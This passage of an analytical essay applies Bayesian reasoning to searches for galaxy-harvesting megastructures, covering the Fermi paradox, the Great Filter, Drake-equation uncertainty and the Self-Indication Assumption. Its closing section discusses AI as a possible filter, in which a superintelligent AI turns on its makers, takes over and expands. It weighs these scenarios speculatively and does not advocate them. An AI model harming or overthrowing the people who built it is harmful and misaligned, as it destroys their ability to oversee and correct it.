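A quiet owner would lose at most a few nearby stars to slow probes before the rest were ready. It could lose a large part of the galaxy to probes travelling close to the speed of light, unless it kept strong forces ready at all times. Either response would involve harvesting many stars, so the owner would no longer be quiet. But if a galaxy had one such war every ten billion years, and the fighting lasted 100,000 years, we would have only about a one in 100,000 chance of seeing it in any particular galaxy.

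The table assumes that a completed swarm is enough to hold a system, but that depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg argues that large distances favour defenders, because targets have time to move and attackers have to bring everything with them. Attackers do better at close quarters, such as in orbit around one planet. A rival that develops in the same system as a guard is therefore probably a greater threat than one arriving from outside, which gives the guard a strong reason to strike first.

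Two mature civilisations meeting at a border would have roughly equal resources, according to Sandberg and colleagues. Each could discourage invasion by threatening to destroy whatever the other might capture. This threat could keep the peace without any visible activity, provided both mainly wanted resources. It would not deter a civilisation that wanted the other's resources destroyed, for example because it believed the other was using them to cause suffering.

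Sandberg is more pessimistic about large numbers of competing killer machines. In his models, each side keeps putting more resources into fighting the others, which leads to a war that astronomers should be able to see. Guards that patrol a galaxy would be much the same machines with different orders. Quiet control therefore looks most stable when one lineage arrived first and its members still agree. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu cite calculations in which a single policy of concealment breaks down across a whole galaxy. Giving all the guards identical rules from the start would reduce this problem, but only if none of them changed the rules later.

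A quiet owner of the Milky Way must also have rules that allow us to exist. The simplest way to avoid rivals would be to stop civilisations from evolving, which hasn't happened here. Sandberg estimates that a fast-moving civilisation might spread widely enough in space to be hard to wipe out only 100 to 200 years after its first radio signals. We sent our first radio signals more than a century ago and nothing has intervened, which is some evidence against guards that attack every young civilisation. Guards that forbid only self-copying probes would have had no reason to act yet. Sandberg points out that we could test for them by building such a probe, but they might respond with an asteroid strike.

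## What the absence of megastructures counts against

A galaxy might look natural because nobody has ever lived there, because its civilisations stayed small, or because its owners use too little energy for us to notice. A survey can't separate these explanations, because its result depends only on a product:

how often civilisations arise × the chance that one expands and harvests × the chance that we would notice

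Suppose n civilisations arise in an average galaxy, and each has an independent chance h of harvesting it. The share of galaxies that somebody has harvested is 1 − e^(−nh), which is close to nh when nh is small. Multiplying this share by the chance that we would notice a harvested galaxy gives the share of galaxies in which we should see signs of harvesting.

| Civilisations per galaxy | Chance that each harvests its galaxy | Share of galaxies harvested | Chance that we notice | Share in which we see something |
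| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in every 100 galaxies | Certain | 1 percent | Certain | 1 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 percent | Certain | 1 percent |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Nearly all | 1 in 100 | 1 percent |

A survey for megastructures would give the same result in a universe with hardly any civilisations, one full of civilisations that leave their galaxies alone, and one in which lineages have harvested nearly every galaxy too lightly for us to notice.

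### A worked example

We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far a survey should change our minds. We multiply the probability we gave each hypothesis before the survey by the probability of the survey's result if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

Curtis and colleagues found no sign of a swarm in 129 galaxies, and we assume for now that they would have spotted any harvested galaxy. If lineages had harvested 10 percent of all galaxies, the chance that all 129 would look natural is 0.9¹²⁹, or about one in a million. The chance is 0.99¹²⁹, or about 0.27, if lineages had harvested 1 percent, and practically 1 if they had harvested one galaxy in a million.

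If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, the survey leaves the first with a probability of about one in a million, the 1 percent hypothesis with 21 percent and the one-in-a-million hypothesis with 79 percent. The survey is strong evidence against harvested galaxies being common, but only weak evidence about whether they are uncommon or almost non-existent.

Real searches miss some swarms. In tests with artificial swarms, the group detected 112 of 129 when the covering fraction was 25 percent, but only 19 when it was 5 percent. Using those numbers in place of 129 gives the chance of finding nothing:

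| Share of galaxies harvested | Perfect detection | Covering fraction of 25 percent | Covering fraction of 5 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 0.000001 | 0.000008 | 0.14 |
| 1 percent | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 1 in a million | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

If the swarms captured only 5 percent of the starlight, the probability that they are in a tenth of all galaxies would fall from 33 percent to 7 percent, which doesn't rule the hypothesis out.

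The calculation also treats each galaxy as a separate trial, which is reasonable if lineages stay in their home galaxies, but if they spread further, neighbouring galaxies will tend to be full or empty together. Robin Hanson's group estimated that each expanding civilisation would eventually hold at least 100,000 galaxies. If territories that large filled a tenth of the universe, a randomly chosen neighbourhood would have up to a 90 percent chance of being empty. A sample of nearby galaxies is therefore strong evidence about lineages that each harvest one galaxy, but much weaker evidence about lineages that cross between galaxies. Astronomers have to look much further away to test for those.

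### What loses credibility and what doesn't

| Hypothesis | Effect of an apparently empty sky | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many galaxies contain a lineage that captures most of the starlight | Nearly eliminated | Searches would have found some of them |
| Visible lineages have filled half the universe at a tenth of the speed of light | Nearly eliminated | Light from hundreds of them would have reached us |
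| Many galaxies contain a lineage that captures a few percent of the starlight | Somewhat weakened | Natural dust can hide that much waste heat |
| Civilisations almost never arise | Strengthened | There would be nothing to see |
| Civilisations are common but stay compact or quiet | Strengthened | There would be nothing we could recognise |
| Visible lineages expand at 99 percent of the speed of light | Strengthened almost as much | They would arrive soon after their light |

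The last three hypotheses become more probable because others become less probable, and the evidence hardly distinguishes between them. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent chance that visible lineages are common, a 30 percent chance that civilisations almost never arise and a 20 percent chance that they are common but quiet. If observations rule out the first possibility, the other two rise to 60 and 40 percent. Rarity is still one and a half times as likely as quietness, as it was before the search. Anyone who concludes from the absence of megastructures that we are alone needs another reason to think civilisations are rare rather than quiet.

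### Why an empty galaxy need not be surprising

One such reason is how little we know about the origin of life. People who expect a crowded galaxy usually rely on the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the share that have planets and the number of habitable planets in each system. It then multiplies the result by the shares of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

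Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. In their toy example, there are nine unknown factors, and each could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives each star a one in a billion chance of producing a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, 21 percent of the galaxies were empty. The average was still 100, but it came largely from a minority of galaxies with very high numbers. The median expected number is only about nine, and a few small factors can easily bring it below one.

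"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" treats the origin of life as by far the most uncertain factor in the Drake equation. Life may have to begin with the chance assembly of large molecules, and the probability of that could fall exponentially with their size, so modest uncertainty about the size becomes enormous uncertainty about the rate. The paper uses a median of one origin of life per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting distribution for N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. It implies a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

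Their result depends mostly on how wide a distribution they chose for the chance that life begins on a habitable planet. A standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude by itself implies a 42 percent chance that life begins on fewer than one in ten billion habitable planets, while 5 orders of magnitude would imply about 2 percent. But they also drew each factor from other people's published estimates, which tend to be optimistic, and still got a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The exact percentages don't deserve much trust, but the general point seems right, because we would need a much better theory of how life begins to be confident that the galaxy should be full.

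They then calculated how different kinds of evidence should change these probabilities:

| Evidence | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52 percent | 38 percent |
| No civilisation found in a sample of 1,000 stars | 53 percent | 39 percent |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57 percent | 42 percent |
| No galaxy with a Type III civilisation | 66 percent | 54 percent |
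| No settlement has ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6 percent | 85 percent |

The row for Type III civilisations is based on an even chance that they are possible and a 1 percent chance that any given civilisation would become one. On those assumptions, the absence of harvested galaxies is moderate evidence that we are alone. The absence of settlers here is much stronger evidence, but only if we are sure that nobody has come. If there is an even chance that settlers would have left nothing we could notice, the 99.6 percent falls to about 68 percent.

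### The Great Filter, behind us or ahead

Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that at least one step on the way from dead matter to a lasting, visible expansion must be extremely improbable. Our past universe contains about a billion trillion stars, and as far as we can tell none has given rise to such an expansion. The steps Hanson lists are a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and expansion.

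The filter is *early* if the improbable steps are behind us and *late* if they are ahead. An early filter means we have already been very lucky, while a late one means that nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage fails to go much further. The easier it was for life to get this far, the more likely it is that the filter is late, and the worse our own chances look.

In a mailing-list reply, Hanson (1996) put our chance of starting an expansion at one in 10²⁰ if the whole filter lies ahead. That figure holds only if we would know about a successful expansion almost anywhere in our past universe. Searches for harvested galaxies support a much weaker filter. Suppose each of the roughly 100,000 galaxies that Roger Griffith's group searched had produced 1,000 civilisations. If none of these galaxies is almost completely harvested, each civilisation probably had less than about a one in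 30 million chance of harvesting its galaxy to that extent. That filter would still be formidable, but trillions of times weaker than Hanson's.

A late filter need not be a disaster. A civilisation that lives happily around one star for a billion years leaves its galaxy unharvested, as does one that dies in a war. Hanson doubts that nearly every civilisation would choose to stay around one star, but he allows that large-scale engineering may be impossible, or that the most useful structures may look natural. In those cases, we could infer very little about our chances of survival from the absence of visible megastructures.

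Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hopes that probes will find Mars completely lifeless. If life had begun independently on two planets in one solar system, life would probably start easily, and more of the filter would have to come later. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out more candidates for an early filter. This reasoning requires separate origins because, as Hanson notes, if life had spread from one planet to the other, we would learn little from finding it on both.

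Bostrom also explains why our existence isn't evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a million billion.

A late filter also has to be extremely reliable. Asteroid impacts are not reliable enough, because some civilisations would escape them by luck. A collapse that set a civilisation back by a few thousand years would make no difference over billions of years. Bostrom therefore thinks the most plausible late filter is a technology that virtually every civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of them.

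Sandberg, Drexler and Ord see little reason to infer from the silence that such a danger awaits us. When they update on the absence of settlement, their median estimate for the share of habitable planets that develop life falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while their median estimate for the lifetime of a detectable civilisation stays at about a million years. We know so little about the origin of life that it could be extremely rare without contradicting anything else we know.

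This is compatible with Bostrom's hope that Mars is lifeless. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the early steps shrank to less than 7 orders of magnitude. Discovering life that arose independently on Mars would remove much of the uncertainty about one of those steps. The discovery could therefore be bad news even though the silence alone is not.

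Kurzweil also favours an early filter, but for a different reason. In *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he starts from estimates that our galaxy has between 10,000 and a million advanced civilisations. He expects a civilisation to need only about 250 years to go from sending messages on horseback to filling its planetary system with intelligence. Many civilisations should therefore be millions of years past that point, and their activity should be obvious. He finds it implausible that all of them have died out or stayed quiet, so he concludes that they don't exist and that ours is the most advanced.

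Kurzweil treats visible expansion as almost inevitable, so he can explain the absence of megastructures only by concluding that civilisations are rare. If he is wrong about what civilisations do with their technology, they could be common. His timetable is also hard to believe, though this is a less serious problem. He forecasts 10⁶⁹ calculations a second by 2100, nearly 10²² times as many as the Sun could power at room temperature if each one erased a bit. But a delay of even 100,000 years would hardly matter to civilisations with a head start of millions of years.

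### Human survival and the speed of travel

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) is more pessimistic about our survival than the other paper, though Toby Ord worked on both. The main difference is that it uses the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours universes with more observers like us.

Their model has three unknowns: the rate γ at which civilisations at our stage appear, the share q of them that go on to expand between galaxies, and the speed v of that expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. The share of space still empty today is e^(−γqv³s), where the constant s reflects how much space and time have been available. The number of civilisations like ours is therefore proportional to γe^(−γqv³s).

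Nobody knows γ even roughly, so Olson and Ord give each order of magnitude the same initial probability, which means weighting each value by 1/γ. Adding up over all values gives

∫ γe^(−γqv³s) × (1/γ) dγ = 1/(qv³s)

The SIA therefore divides the probability of each value of q by q and the probability of each value of v by v³, then rescales the results. It favours a low chance of expansion and a low speed, because both leave more room for civilisations like ours. Someone who began with even odds on maximum speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c would end up 99.9 percent sure of the lower one.

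A search that finds nothing reverses some of this. If it would have found a share F of the lineages whose light has reached us, the factor for speed becomes 1/(v³ + F(1 − v³)). For the same two speeds, the results are:

| Share of visible lineages the search would find | Probability of 0.1c after finding none |
| --- | --- |
| None | 99.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 98.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 88 percent |
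| 50 percent | 63 percent |
| All | 50 percent |

If civilisations are numerous and travel slowly, many expanding lineages should be in view. A thorough search that finds none makes that combination unlikely. Olson and Ord don't estimate F for existing surveys, but it must be well below 1 if many lineages capture only a few percent of the starlight.

The search does not change the estimate of q, the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand. If q were ten times lower and there were ten times as many civilisations at our stage, the number of expanding lineages would be the same, and so would the results of a sky survey. The self-indication assumption (SIA), however, would favour the larger population.

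This matters for human survival because a civilisation has to survive before it can expand. Olson and Ord split q into separate hurdles and find that, under the SIA, every independent hurdle looks harder to pass. Someone who initially thought a 90 percent and a 9 percent chance of survival equally likely would become 91 percent confident in the lower figure. Only our own success in starting an expansion would cancel the shift.

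The pessimism therefore comes from combining the SIA with the fact that we live in an unoccupied region, and no survey of distant galaxies can strengthen or weaken it. Olson and Ord suggest an indirect test, since the same reasoning implies that fast interstellar travel will prove surprisingly difficult. They point to Breakthrough Starshot, a project to develop a tiny probe that would travel at 0.2c. If much higher speeds turn out to be practical over long distances, something is wrong with their model or with the SIA, and the warning about survival loses its support.

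### Could AI be the filter?

Bostrom's list of possible late filters includes superintelligent AI with destructive goals. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Garrett uses this idea to explain why we haven't detected other civilisations. He argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so civilisations face its dangers while they still live on one planet. They might use it in weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might decide that its makers are a nuisance. Garrett suggests that civilisations therefore last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, the number of civilisations broadcasting in the galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times that lifetime in years, or one to two.

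This could explain why we hear no radio signals, but it is a much weaker explanation for the absence of megastructures. Garrett's numbers imply that a new civilisation appears every 100 years, which adds up to 100 million in ten billion years. If only one in a million left behind machines able and willing to harvest the galaxy, there would have been about 100 attempts. Garrett says machines would be especially well suited to spreading through space. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that we should then see signs of the machines.

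In *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Lewis (2015) builds on a remark by Hanson to turn this objection into a general argument. An AI that destroys its makers and spreads through space is a lasting, expanding lineage. If many civilisations had ended that way, we should see their AIs, or the AIs should already have wiped us out. Lewis concludes that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should expect expanding AI to be the main danger. Conversely, someone who thinks most civilisations fall to such an AI should conclude that civilisations are rare.

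Suppose that 1,000 civilisations had arisen in each of the 129 surveyed galaxies and that an AI had replaced every one. With perfect detection, finding no harvested galaxies would imply that fewer than about one AI in 43,000 had harvested its galaxy. Whatever stopped the AIs from expanding would then explain the silence, rather than the takeovers themselves.

The machines might not outlast their makers. That could happen in Garrett's nuclear war, or if an AI killed the people who ran its power stations before it could run them itself. Ivliev places the filter just before a civilisation has AI-run industry that can extend itself in space, and an AI that destroyed its makers before then might leave nothing behind. But this would have to happen almost every time to explain the absence of megastructures. A war that left some survivors would only delay the next attempt, and an AI clever enough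 to defeat its makers might well wait until it no longer needed them.

An AI might also survive but have no interest in expanding. It might only want to keep its reward signal at the maximum, or have a task it could finish at home. Such an AI could still want spare equipment and protection from rivals, but it wouldn't need a galaxy for either. This would explain the absence of megastructures only if almost every AI had similarly limited goals. That might happen if civilisations everywhere built AI in much the same way, but we have no evidence that they do.

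Selection effects also weaken Lewis's argument. If AIs expand at nearly the speed of light, an empty sky is almost no evidence against them. How much we can learn from our own survival depends, as with Fact A, on how we reason about our place among observers.

Even where the argument works, it counts equally against expansion by civilisations that keep control of their AI. Imagine that one of three fates is typical of civilisations and that each is equally likely to be the typical one. An AI takes over and expands, the makers expand and stay in control, or nobody visibly expands. If civilisations are common, the silence rules out the first two. If ours is the only civilisation in view, it rules out nothing. The result depends on how likely we thought it beforehand that civilisations are rare:

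| Typical fate | Before looking | After, if rarity had a 50 percent chance | After, if rarity had a 90 percent chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI takes over and expands | 33 percent | 25 percent | 32 percent |
| The makers expand and stay in control | 33 percent | 25 percent | 32 percent |
| Nobody visibly expands | 33 percent | 50 percent | 36 percent |

In both cases an AI takeover becomes somewhat less likely, but a future in which the makers expand and stay in control becomes less likely by exactly the same factor. The absence of megastructures therefore gives us no reason to expect that we could control an AI capable of expanding. If civilisations are probably rare, it barely changes the risk. Lewis accepts this, and gives the example of a universe in which intelligent life has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of evolving on a given planet and then only a one in ten chance of surviving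 the arrival of superintelligent AI. The sky would be empty because intelligent life hardly ever evolved, and AI would still be extremely dangerous to anyone who built it.
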